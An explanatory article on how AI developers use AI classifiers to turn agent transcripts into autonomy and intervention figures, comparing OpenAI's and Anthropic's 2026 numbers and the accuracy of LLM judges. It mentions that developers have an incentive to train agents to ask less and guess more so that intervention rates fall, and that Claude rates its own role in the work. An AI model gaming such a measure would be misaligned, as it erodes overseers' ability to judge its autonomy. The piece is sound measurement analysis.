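# Using an AI classifier to measure how often AI agents need human help

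## How an AI classifier produces an autonomy figure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. For example, a person might ask an agent to find out why a program crashed. The agent then opens files, runs commands, reads the results and tries again until it finishes or gives up. An autonomy figure is any published number that measures how much work agents do without human help.

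In September 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic published autonomy figures about their own research staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September, reported how often people had intervened in tasks that the company's agents completed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, estimated how much of the company's research and development (R&D) its Claude models lead. Both companies tied their figures to recursive self-improvement, the prospect that AI systems will build more capable successors with little or no human work. Outsiders cannot watch this happen inside a company, so legislators and journalists have little besides such percentages by which to judge how far it has gone.

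Each percentage is based on thousands of judgements about whether the agent succeeded, how hard the task was, and whether a person helped. Developers now leave many of these judgements to an AI classifier (or judge), an AI model that reads the record of a piece of work and labels it, for example, as "succeeded" or "needed help".

### From transcripts to a percentage

Autonomy figures are usually based on session transcripts, which record what the user wrote and what the agent wrote and did. Turning transcripts into a figure takes six steps. The company and numbers in the example below are hypothetical.

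The first step is to sample sessions, say 1,000 from the past six months, which requires deciding whose sessions count. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its usage data cover most but not all agent use. Heavy users can also skew the sample. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If heavy users also open more sessions, a simple random sample of sessions will mostly reflect the habits of a minority.

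The next step is to divide the sessions into tasks, since one session may hold several unrelated requests and one piece of work may run over several sessions. This division can change the autonomy figure. Suppose a user asks for a chart, receives it, and then writes "now use the July data". If the classifier treats the exchange as one task, it may label the second message a correction and count one task with human help. If it treats the second message as a new request, it counts two tasks without help.

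The classifier then labels each task as a success, a failure or uncertain. Sometimes the transcript shows the outcome, because a test passed or the user thanked the agent and moved on. Often the transcript ends without showing whether the result was any good. Automatically logged data can help. In a study of how people use its coding agent, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and sort the session by type of work, then checked the labels against data that its software logs for every session, such as whether any lines of code changed.

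The classifier then estimates how long a skilled person would have needed for the task. Developers use this time as a stand-in for difficulty, because a single success rate for ten-minute fixes and day-long projects would mostly reflect the mix of the two. Anthropic found in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Claude, that the success rate falls as the human time rises. In most cases no person ever did the task, so there is no measured time to compare the estimate with. The estimate still determines how the task is grouped, and a task put at three and a half hours falls in a different group from one put at four and a half.

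In the fifth step, the classifier looks for interventions. An intervention is something a human does during a task that changes the task's course. The exact definition varies between studies, so an autonomy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

The last step is a division, and the result depends heavily on which tasks the denominator includes. Suppose 200 of the company's tasks would take a person four to eight hours. The classifier marks 100 of them as successes, 40 as failures and 60 as uncertain. It finds an intervention in 55 of the successes and none in 40. It abstains on the remaining 5, marking them as uncertain, and the company leaves them out. The intervention rate, the share of successful tasks with at least one intervention, is 55 out of 95, or 58%.

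The company could publish that number, but even with every label correct, it could instead report that its agents worked alone in 42% of these successful tasks. It could also report that only 40 of all 200 tasks its staff handed over (20%) ended in a known success without help. The success rate also depends on how the company counts uncertain cases. It is 71% (100 out of 140) if the company drops them and 50% if it keeps them in the denominator.

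### Why developers give the job to an AI

The obvious reason to use an AI classifier is the volume of transcripts. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint also reported that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000. Together, these figures imply roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

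A random sample of 1,000 tasks is enough to estimate a share near one half to within about 3 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, so nobody has to read every transcript. More detailed results require more tasks. A developer that wants a separate figure for each combination of seven months and five difficulty levels needs 1,750 tasks, even at only 50 per combination. Anthropic's index drew on about 15,000 tasks. If a person needed 20 minutes to read each transcript (a hypothetical figure, and not a generous one for a long transcript), the reading would take 5,000 hours, or 625 working days, and the company would have to repeat the work for the next edition.

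The expertise needed for human review is therefore a bigger constraint than the volume of material. A reader has to understand an experiment to tell whether a user's remark rescued it or was just conversation. The people who understand it are the researchers, whose time the company is trying to save.

The third reason to use a classifier is confidentiality, because it can label a transcript without any colleague or outsider reading it. Transcripts from a research department contain unreleased methods and results, as well as remarks that staff may regret. The practice comes from the study of ordinary customers. For a report on how people used Claude in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user allowed and whether Claude succeeded. The research institute Epoch AI has suggested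 sorting AI developers' internal usage logs by type of research work in a similar way, and pointed to Clio, Anthropic's system for studying real-world use while preserving privacy.

These are good reasons to have an AI label most of the transcripts, but weaker reasons to have it label all of them. A handful of cleared employees could label a few hundred, and without some human labels the developer can't directly measure how often the classifier is wrong.

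### Sensitivity and specificity

A classifier can miss human help that took place or report help where there was none. Sensitivity is the share of helped tasks that the classifier marks as helped. Specificity is the share of unhelped tasks that it marks as unhelped.

The table shows ten hypothetical sessions, each with one successful task. The third column gives the reference label, which here is the judgment of a careful person who knows all the facts. The fourth gives the classifier's label.

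| Session | What happened | Human help? | Classifier's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent repairs a failing test; user writes nothing after the request | No | No help | Correct |
| 2 | User points the agent to the right settings file after two failed attempts | Yes | Help | Correct |
| 3 | User stops a run and orders a smaller one | Yes | Help | Correct |
| 4 | User writes "nice, looks good" halfway through | No | Help | False alarm |
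| 5 | User quietly fixes a line of code in another window | Yes | No help | Missed |
| 6 | Agent writes a plotting script and finishes alone | No | No help | Correct |
| 7 | User rejects the agent's plan and proposes another | Yes | Help | Correct |
| 8 | Agent hits an error and works around it | No | No help | Correct |
| 9 | User asks "are you sure the data is shuffled?" and the agent finds its mistake | Yes | No help | Missed |
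| 10 | Agent delivers a summary; user closes the session | No | No help | Correct |

Five sessions had human help (2, 3, 5, 7 and 9), and the classifier caught three of them, so its sensitivity is 60%. The other five had none (1, 4, 6, 8 and 10), and the classifier marked four of those correctly, so its specificity is 80%. The true intervention rate is 50%, but the classifier labeled four sessions "help" (2, 3, 4 and 7), so a company relying on it would publish 40%.

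The classifier is right in seven cases out of ten, but this accuracy score does not show that it misses help more often than it reports help that did not happen, which makes the agents look more independent than they are. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is enough alone. A classifier that marked every session as helped would have a sensitivity of 100% but would be worthless, because its specificity would be zero.

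### OpenAI's intervention figure

OpenAI published its figure alongside an announcement that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". To study whether agents succeed at what researchers ask of them, OpenAI used what it calls an "agentic classifier". The term usually means a classifier that is itself an agent and can look for evidence in several steps, whereas a simpler classifier reads a text once and answers.

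OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across several bands of difficulty, measured by estimated human time. It also reported that in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. OpenAI commented that agents still need significant human steering, especially as tasks become more complex.

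The second result qualifies the first claim. Most successes involved some human intervention even at four to eight hours, which is at most one working day and well short of the "few days" in the definition of the intern. The two are consistent because the definition includes human direction, but the claim does not mean that the assistant can work alone for days.

These results cover only some of the researchers' sessions. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth" outcome, meaning evidence of what really happened. The success and intervention charts both leave out cases that the classifier marked as uncertain. The success chart also leaves out every point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

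That last filter is standard statistical practice. With 50 independent sessions, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and with fewer sessions the estimate is close to noise. The condition on users also makes sense, because 50 sessions from three people would mostly show how those three people work. OpenAI mentions no such filter for the intervention chart, so its values for rare kinds of task may rest on fewer cases.

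The effect of requiring a findable outcome is harder to assess, because it could push the intervention rate in either direction. Tasks with a clear outcome tend to have a clear test, such as whether code runs. An agent can use the same test to check its own work, so it should need less help, and the published rate would then be too low for research work in general. But an outcome is also easier to find when the user came back to the session and commented. Sessions with talkative users would then be more likely to be counted, and these also have more interventions, which would raise the rate. Only data can show which effect is larger, and the size of the excluded group would be a first clue to how much the requirement matters.

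The intervention rate counts only successful tasks, so it leaves out tasks that failed despite three corrections and tasks that failed because the user never looked. If researchers became impatient and abandoned struggling agents they used to rescue, the rescued successes would disappear from the count while the unaided ones remained, and the intervention rate would fall even though the agents had not improved. The intervention rate should therefore be reported with the success rate, and OpenAI was right to show both for each time band.

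Fortune (2026) described the post as an unusually granular picture of automation inside a leading AI company, but OpenAI said less about the classifier. It reports no sensitivity, specificity or simpler measure of error. It also does not state outright whether the agentic classifier that labelled success also labelled interventions. The two results appear in the same paragraph, which suggests that it did, but OpenAI could instead have counted user messages after the first request, which would have given a rather different number. OpenAI does not define "intervention" either. The period is also slightly unclear, because the text refers to the last six months while the chart's caption gives January to July, which is seven months if both January and July are complete.

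How much these gaps affect a claim as modest as "over half" depends on the true rate. If it is 80%, even a mediocre classifier would probably still find a majority, but if it is 48%, slightly more false positives than false negatives could have created one. The phrase "over half" doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and counts success metrics among those that are complex to develop and validate.

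### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company presents as a prototype, attempts to measure how much of its entire AI research and development Claude performs. The index places work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). The headline figure is based on AL4, "leads", where a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task.

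This method differs from the chain described above mainly in that it starts by sampling people. For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20% of the relevant staff, which produced about 15,000 tasks in 542 categories. A Claude model working as a research agent gathers evidence about how the work came about, and a separate Claude judge assigns the automation level. Mint reported that the evidence comes from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation.

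The result for August was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. AI either collaborated with people or led on more than 90% of the work, a figure that includes the 26%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, as if this were a separate quantity. Subtracting the 26% leaves at least about 64% for collaboration in the narrow sense (AL3), where the AI may do large portions of a task but under close human direction.

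That large group at AL3 helps explain how the share at AL4 could grow so fast. Because the scale has discrete levels, gradual change can appear as a jump. If most categories of work are just below the line between close direction and supervision, then a moderate improvement in the models, or moderately looser habits among staff, will move many of them across it within the same few months. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore good evidence that something changed at Anthropic between February and August, provided the judge applied the same standard throughout, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as autonomous.

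Splitting the work between a research agent and a judge lets the judge rule on collected evidence without having to search at the same time. A human checker could in principle read the same file and reach their own verdict. But the judge cannot weigh what the research agent failed to find. An agent's actions leave logs, while an idea that two researchers work out over lunch may leave only one line on Slack, or nothing. If the records contain little of the human thinking, even a careful judge will tend to assign too high a level of autonomy.

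A headline figure for the share of "work" that AI leads also needs a unit, because "work" can mean categories, tasks or hours. Suppose AI leads in 3 out of 10 categories, and these are quick, routine jobs that make up 60% of all tasks but 20% of all hours. AI then leads 30% of the work measured by categories, 60% by tasks and 20% by hours.

According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that developers lack a standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. In this case, Claude is rating its own role. Anthropic tested the ratings in an agreement study with its own staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company has also let outsiders examine the wider question of its pace of development, and that the nonprofit METR published an assessment of it in November 2026.

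### Why the two figures cannot stand side by side

The two companies' figures don't belong in one ranking, because the comparison fails at nearly every point. At OpenAI, people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the agents completed somewhat less than half alone. At Anthropic, Claude leads 26%. Ranking these figures together would make OpenAI's agents seem well ahead.

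| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Tasks with at least one intervention | Work at the level "leads" |
| Out of what | Successful agent tasks of 4–8 hours with a known outcome | All AI R&D work measured, with or without AI |
| Material | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Slack and other internal work records |
| Period | Six months, with a chart for January to July 2026 | August 2026, compared with February |
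| Result | Over half | 26% |

The difference in denominators alone rules out the comparison. OpenAI's denominator includes only tasks that a researcher chose to give to an agent and that ended well. Anthropic's includes work done without AI, because its scale starts at AL0. A company whose agents never need help could still score low on Anthropic's index if its staff rarely use them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat human involvement differently. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a new test for a model. The agent works for some hours, she corrects one mistaken assumption, and it finishes the job. OpenAI would count this as a task with an intervention, on any usual reading of that word. Anthropic could well rate it AL4, because the AI completed most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. The same task would then raise both the share of work that needs help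 and the share that AI leads. Conversely, a researcher might spend two weeks designing an experiment and give an agent five small scripts to write, all of which it finishes alone. These would be five unaided successes in a count of agent tasks, even though the human plainly led the project as a whole.

Even within one company, how autonomous agents appear depends on the unit of measurement. In a later Anthropic report, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This waiting time partly reflects how available users are, since an agent also waits when its user is at lunch or busy with four other agents. Measuring autonomy by time can therefore make agents look more dependent on people than they are.

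Both companies used tools from Epoch AI, but they used different ones, so neither company's results can be converted into the other's. OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy of research work, which lists kinds of activity from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, to sort what its agents produce by purpose. Anthropic used the automation scale, which sorts work by who does it. OpenAI has called for shared standards of measurement, and Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable data. Until they agree on a definition of help and a common denominator, a trend within one company's series is more informative than any difference between the two, provided the method stays fixed.

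## Deciding what counts as human help

A developer has to choose which human acts count as help before it can measure how often people help its agents. This choice alone can change the intervention rate from 0% to 100% on the same transcripts.

In a hypothetical session, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model's test scores fell after a software update and to fix the fault. The agent asks permission to run a script, and she approves. It asks which of two datasets to test on, and she picks the newer one. Halfway through, she also asks for a chart of the scores by language. Later she notices that the agent is reading an outdated settings file and tells it where the current one is. The agent finds the fault, fixes it and delivers the chart. The table shows the number of her interventions under three definitions.

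| What the researcher did | Narrow: doing part of the agent's work | Middle: correcting an error | Broad: writing anything that adds information or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the script | No | No | No |
| Picked the dataset | No | No | Yes |
| Asked for a chart | No | No | Yes |
| Pointed to the right settings file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interventions | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A company that wants to know how much labour its agents save might choose the narrow definition. The middle one makes more sense for measuring reliability. The broad one suits a company worried about demands on people's attention, though it should then count the approval too. If 100 successful tasks all went like this one, the intervention rate would be 0% under the narrow definition and 100% under the other two. The rate is the same whether each task had one intervention or three, so the average number of interventions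 per task is worth publishing too.

### Five kinds of act

Approving a step is the weakest form of help. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents. An approval lets the agent continue with its plan, whereas a refusal changes the course of the task. Approvals are also poor evidence that anyone was paying attention. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide to working with coding agents, describes the typical failure as "approval fatigue", where every approval feels the same whatever it is for. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature that passes some final approvals to a second AI agent, so no human gives those approvals.

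Answering an agent's question can be real help or a formality. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped to ask for missing passwords or access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. An agent that lacks a password may otherwise be able to do the work, so a company should record answers that supply one separately from decisions about method.

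Counting users' answers to an agent's questions as help also gives developers an incentive to train the agent to ask less and guess more, since this could lower its intervention rate. Anthropic regards stopping to ask as a useful safety property, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But if no answers count as help, an agent that leaves every hard decision to its user looks fully independent.

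Users also add requirements, as the researcher did with her chart. The agent had made no mistake, but she wanted more than she had first asked for. New requirements are easy to confuse with corrections, since "add labels to the axes" could be either. A workable test is to count the message as a correction if a competent colleague would have understood the original request to include labels.

Corrections are the clearest case of help, and taking over is the most drastic. But some users take over because they always planned to do the last part themselves, such as testing or releasing the result. A company that counts every takeover as help will overestimate how often its agents need it.

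### Why an interruption is ambiguous

Interruptions are a poor measure of how independently an agent works, although they are easy to count because software logs them automatically. Anthropic found this when it compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. This suggests that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones, which taken alone would suggest the opposite.

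The two trends are compatible because the two groups object to mistakes in different ways. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who have turned on automatic approval must interrupt the agent as it works. The same objection therefore appears as a refusal in one transcript and an interruption in the other. Anthropic prefers this explanation, which is plausible, but also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. The default settings also matter, because they push new users towards approving each step.

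Users interrupt agents for equally mixed reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, again sorted by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help from the agent to continue alone, which is closer to a success than a failure. In another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally. So only about a third of interruptions clearly helped improve the agent's work.

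Anthropic also found that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall in interventions more convincing, because staff who had merely stopped checking the agent's work probably wouldn't have got better results. But the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the average covers sessions in general, so the two numbers may describe largely different work. Claude also judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

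The average number of interventions per session can fall without changing the intervention rate, which is the share of sessions with at least one intervention. If every session had five or six interventions in August and three or four in December, the rate would be 100% in both months. The study's main text also does not define "intervention". If the count included approvals, staff could have lowered it by turning on automatic approval.

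### Help received and help needed

A transcript records the help an agent received, but whether the agent needed that help depends on what would have happened without it. In the hypothetical session, the agent might have noticed the outdated settings file by itself a minute later, when its first test gave odd results. An impatient user can therefore make an agent look more dependent than it is. If the user is absent, the agent looks more independent than it is, because the transcript shows no interventions even when the agent needed help.

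OpenAI found that people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and commented that its agents still need significant human steering. The count alone doesn't establish that the agents needed this steering, only that they received it. The comment is probably right, though, since busy researchers have little reason to steer agents that manage well alone.

A developer could estimate the need for help by running the same tasks again without the human. For example, it could take 100 successful tasks in which someone intervened, restore the files to their original state and give the agent only the first request. If 30 of the repeat runs succeed, the help was probably unnecessary in about 30 cases. The agent's results vary from run to run, so each task needs several attempts. The developer also has to add any later requirements, such as a chart, to the first request,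 because otherwise the agent could fail for omitting something it was never asked to do. The agent may ask questions during the repeat runs, so the developer needs a standard reply, such as "use your best judgement". This method is expensive, and it can't be used where the original work changed something outside the company's files.

Benchmarks address the same question differently, because the agent usually works without human help. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the test tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In ordinary use, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is the time the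 agent ran.

Agents do less well on the Remote Labor Index, a harder test that measures the share of projects a model can automate in full. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. People choose which tasks to give an agent and tend to choose ones it can do, so the best model's failure rate of about 84% isn't a measure of how often agents need help with their work. A little help also might not have saved the projects that failed.

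### Help outside the transcript

Some human help is easy to miss because the user gives it in a new session. When an agent goes wrong, the user often finds it easier to start a new session with a better request than to correct the agent in the old one. The correction is then part of the first message, where it looks like an ordinary instruction. A company that treats each session separately will record a failure and an unaided success, rather than one success with help.

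Repairs made after a session are equally hard to see. An agent may deliver code that passes its tests, and a colleague may rewrite half of it the next morning. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, acknowledges that it cannot measure whether people later used or discarded the code. Anthropic's autonomy study has a similar gap, because when an agent seems to act alone, a person may still review its work at a later step that Anthropic cannot observe.

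People also help in advance. Many teams write project notes that the agent loads at the start of each session, and good notes can prevent mistakes that users would otherwise have to correct. It would be odd to count the notes as an intervention in every session that uses them, but if a team improves its notes in July and the intervention rate falls in August, part of the improvement comes from human work.

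A published intervention rate that ignores restarts and later repairs is likely to be too low, making agents look more independent than they are. A company can catch some of the missing help by linking sessions in which the same person works on the same files within a day or two. It can also compare the code the agent delivered with the version staff finally adopted.

### Session, task or single action

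The intervention rate also depends on whether the company counts sessions or tasks. Suppose a session contains four tasks and the user corrects one of them. The intervention rate is 100% if the company counts sessions and 25% if it counts tasks. If staff later start a new session for each task, the session-based rate also falls to 25%, even though the agent and the help it receives haven't changed.

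Session length also affects averages. Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code session had only about four turns, so the internal average of 5.4 interventions per session is surprisingly high. Staff sessions may have been longer than customers' sessions, a few very long sessions may have raised the average, or the definition of an intervention may have been broad.

Sometimes a developer cannot choose the unit it measures. When customers build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic receives separate requests that it cannot reliably join into sessions, so it labelled single tool calls, which are individual actions such as running a command or sending a message. It estimated that a human was involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Because these percentages count actions, an agent that edits a file 100 times counts 100 times as much as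 one that sends a single email, and Anthropic points out that long workflows are therefore overrepresented.

Changing the unit can reverse a trend. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a novice typically led to about five actions by Claude, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. Suppose these numbers also held for the new and experienced users whose interruptions Anthropic counted, although they are not the same groups because Anthropic rated expertise separately for each task. New users would interrupt 5 times in 100 turns, or 500 actions, which is once per 100 actions. Experienced users would interrupt 9 times in 100 turns, or 1,200 actions, which is 0.75 times per 100 actions. Experienced users would therefore interrupt more often per turn but less often per action.

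The task is usually the best unit for an intervention rate, because it corresponds to something a person wanted done. A task should include every session the person needed to get it done. But somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, whereas software can count sessions and tool calls without judgement.

### Epoch AI's scale and other graded measures

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a one-word hint from a complete rescue. Epoch AI's automation scale is the best-known graded alternative in AI research, partly because Anthropic adopted it for its R&D Automation Index. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty kinds of research task and rates how far current AI automates each one.

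| Level | What AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up | Work as before |
| AL2, assists | A real gain in speed or quality on parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
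| AL4, leads | Most of the task from start to finish, after a broad request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 currently matters most, because Anthropic's 26% is the share of work at AL4. Which of the two levels applies depends on how broad the request was, how much of the task the AI completed, and who made the decisions and assembled the pieces. The hypothetical session about the fall in test scores would be AL4 despite the researcher's correction, because the human's role at that level includes correcting the AI's course.

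She could also have reached the same repair by asking the agent to list the recent changes to the software, telling it to test the third one, and then asking for a new version of one function, which she inserted herself. The agent would have made no mistakes, but the work would be AL3 because she chose every step and put the result together. A count of corrections would rank this session as the more autonomous of the two, while Epoch AI's scale ranks it lower.

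Work is harder to rate when the criteria conflict. For example, an agent may receive a broad request, which suggests AL4, but return every ten minutes for the person to make a decision, which suggests AL3. A company needs a written rule for these cases, such as rating the work AL3 if the person chose the method at most of the turning points. A different rule could move a whole category of work from one level to the other. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective".

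Raters can also confuse what AI could do with what it did. Mint and Business Today both describe AL4 as work that AI "can" mostly complete, so a rater who follows that wording might give AL4 to a task that Claude could have led but that a person directed closely. The sources also define AL5 differently. Epoch AI allows a little human involvement, whereas Mint describes an AI system that finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involvement. Neither version describes Anthropic's research today. METR found in its November 2026 assessment that human researchers remained in control, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

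Another option is to count decisions. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and assign each one to Claude or to the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Counting decisions is more informative than a single rate because it shows which kinds of decisions people still make. It also requires more judgement, since somebody must first decide which decisions were meaningful.

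Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 measures autonomy by how much freedom Claude has to make decisions, not by the number of corrections. It separately classifies conversations as "directive" when the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August and then fell to 32% in November.

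The two measures can give different results for the same conversation. If a user asks for a translation of one paragraph and gets it at once, the conversation is directive, but Claude had little to decide. A user who asks Claude to investigate a drop in sales and then exchanges six messages with it about the findings gives it far more freedom, though that conversation isn't directive. The fall in directive use after August therefore doesn't show that users trusted Claude with fewer decisions. Anthropic suggests new features, such as creating files, may have encouraged people to go back and forth more.

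### A short codebook

A codebook is the set of written rules that human raters and the classifier use to label each case. The one below counts an act as help if, after the first request, a person contributes information, a decision or work towards what that request covered. Under these rules, the researcher's session has two interventions: the choice of dataset and the correction about the settings file. A company that prefers another definition can keep the rows and change the labels, but it should record each kind of act separately so that readers can recalculate the rate under their own definition. If it later changes a rule, it should relabel a sample of older tasks so that readers can tell a change in the agents from a change in the rules.

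| Borderline case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User approves an action | Not help | The agent continues with its own plan |
| User refuses an action | Help (correction) | The agent has to change its plan |
| User supplies a password | Not help (access) | The obstacle was permission, not ability |
| User picks one of two approaches that the agent offered | Help (answer) | The user decided how to do the task |
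| User replies "you choose" | Not help | The agent still makes the decision |
| User asks "are you sure?" and the agent finds an error | Help (correction) | The question changed the result |
| User asks "are you sure?" and nothing changes | Not help | The task continues as before |
| User asks for something outside the first request | New task | The agent had not failed at the old one |
| User stops the agent and finishes the original task by hand | Help (takeover) | A person did part of the requested work |
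| User starts a new session with a corrected request | Help (correction) | Both sessions belong to one task |
| Colleague repairs the agent's error the next day | Help (takeover), if records show it | The agent's version was not good enough |
| Another AI agent sends the correction | Not human help | No person acted |
| User pastes in a customer's complaint for the agent to sort | Not help | The text is material for the task, not guidance |

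## Setting up the classifier and knowing its usual errors

Once a company has a codebook, it has to decide what the classifier reads, whether the classifier can check the agent's work, how many questions it answers at once, whether it may abstain, and how many judges label each task. Each choice makes particular errors more likely.

Most tests of AI judges on agents' work measure how well the judges identify successful runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at a task). Success determines which tasks are counted in the intervention rate. People label a set of runs as successes or failures, and researchers compare the judge's labels with theirs. Precision is the share of the judge's "success" labels that are correct. Recall (the sensitivity of the success label) is the share of real successes that the judge labels "success".

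Recall divided by precision gives the number of successes the judge counts for every real one. A judge with 70% precision and 84% recall counts 1.2, which makes agents look better than they are. With 84% precision and 70% recall, it would count only 0.83. Studies often also report an agreement rate, which is the judge's accuracy against human labels.

### How accurate judges have been

In 2025, judges mostly counted too many successes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with labels from six experts on 1,302 runs by web agents, which do browser tasks such as buying a product or updating a work schedule. None of the judges reached 70% precision. The most precise one, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, counted about 19% more successes than the experts did. On one group of tasks, the experts found that an agent using Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 33% of the time, while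 the GPT-4o judge put its success rate at 53%.

The direction of the error can depend on the model the judge uses. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had people label the runs of six web agents on 300 tasks, then compared these labels with those of WebJudge, an AI judge they had developed. WebJudge agreed with people in 83.6% of cases when it used GPT-4o and in 85.7% when it used o4-mini, another OpenAI model, but the two versions erred in opposite directions.

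The rate of each kind of error can be estimated from the published success rates. The average success rate was 47% according to the GPT-4o version and 39% according to people, so false successes exceeded missed successes by about 8 percentage points. Together, the two kinds of error affected about 16% of runs, so roughly 12% were false successes and 4% were missed ones. Precision was therefore about 74% and recall about 89%. The same calculation for the o4-mini version gives a precision of about 85% and a recall of about 77%, so that version was too strict.

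Newer judges also tend to be strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs, and even the best combination of the precision and recall values it reports would undercount successes by about a sixth. The exception was Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability of success and was far too lenient at the standard cut-off. Part of the strictness may come from missing evidence, because the judges saw no screenshots and only the first 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step. But *StructAgent* (2026) tested a judge that did see screenshots, and it was also strict. On 150 web runs, it labeled 14 successes as failures and 7 failures as successes.

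| Test | Judge | Precision | Recall | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 83% | False success |
| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge with GPT-4o | about 74% | about 89% | False success |
| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge with o4-mini | about 85% | about 77% | Missed success |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Newer general-purpose models | 77–89% | 35–65% | Missed success |
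| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Kev-4B | 65% | 88% | False success |

A company that wants an accurate success rate shouldn't choose its judge by precision alone. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of six judging methods and five models on 931 human-labelled runs by agents that operate smartphones. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on real successes and on real failures, best predicted how close the judge's success rates came to the human ones. Precision did not predict this. High precision matters more when a developer uses the judge to select successful runs as training data, which was one of the uses Lù and colleagues had in mind.

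### What the judge sees

Showing the judge only the agent's final message takes the least compute, but that message may be wrong. Xue and colleagues tested two older judges, both using GPT-4o, that were given more than the final message. One received all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and agreed with people in 74% of cases. It often marked failures as successes, which Xue and colleagues attributed mainly to invented claims in the agents' answers. The other received the list of actions but only the last screenshot, and agreed with people in 79% of cases. It missed evidence in the earlier screenshots.

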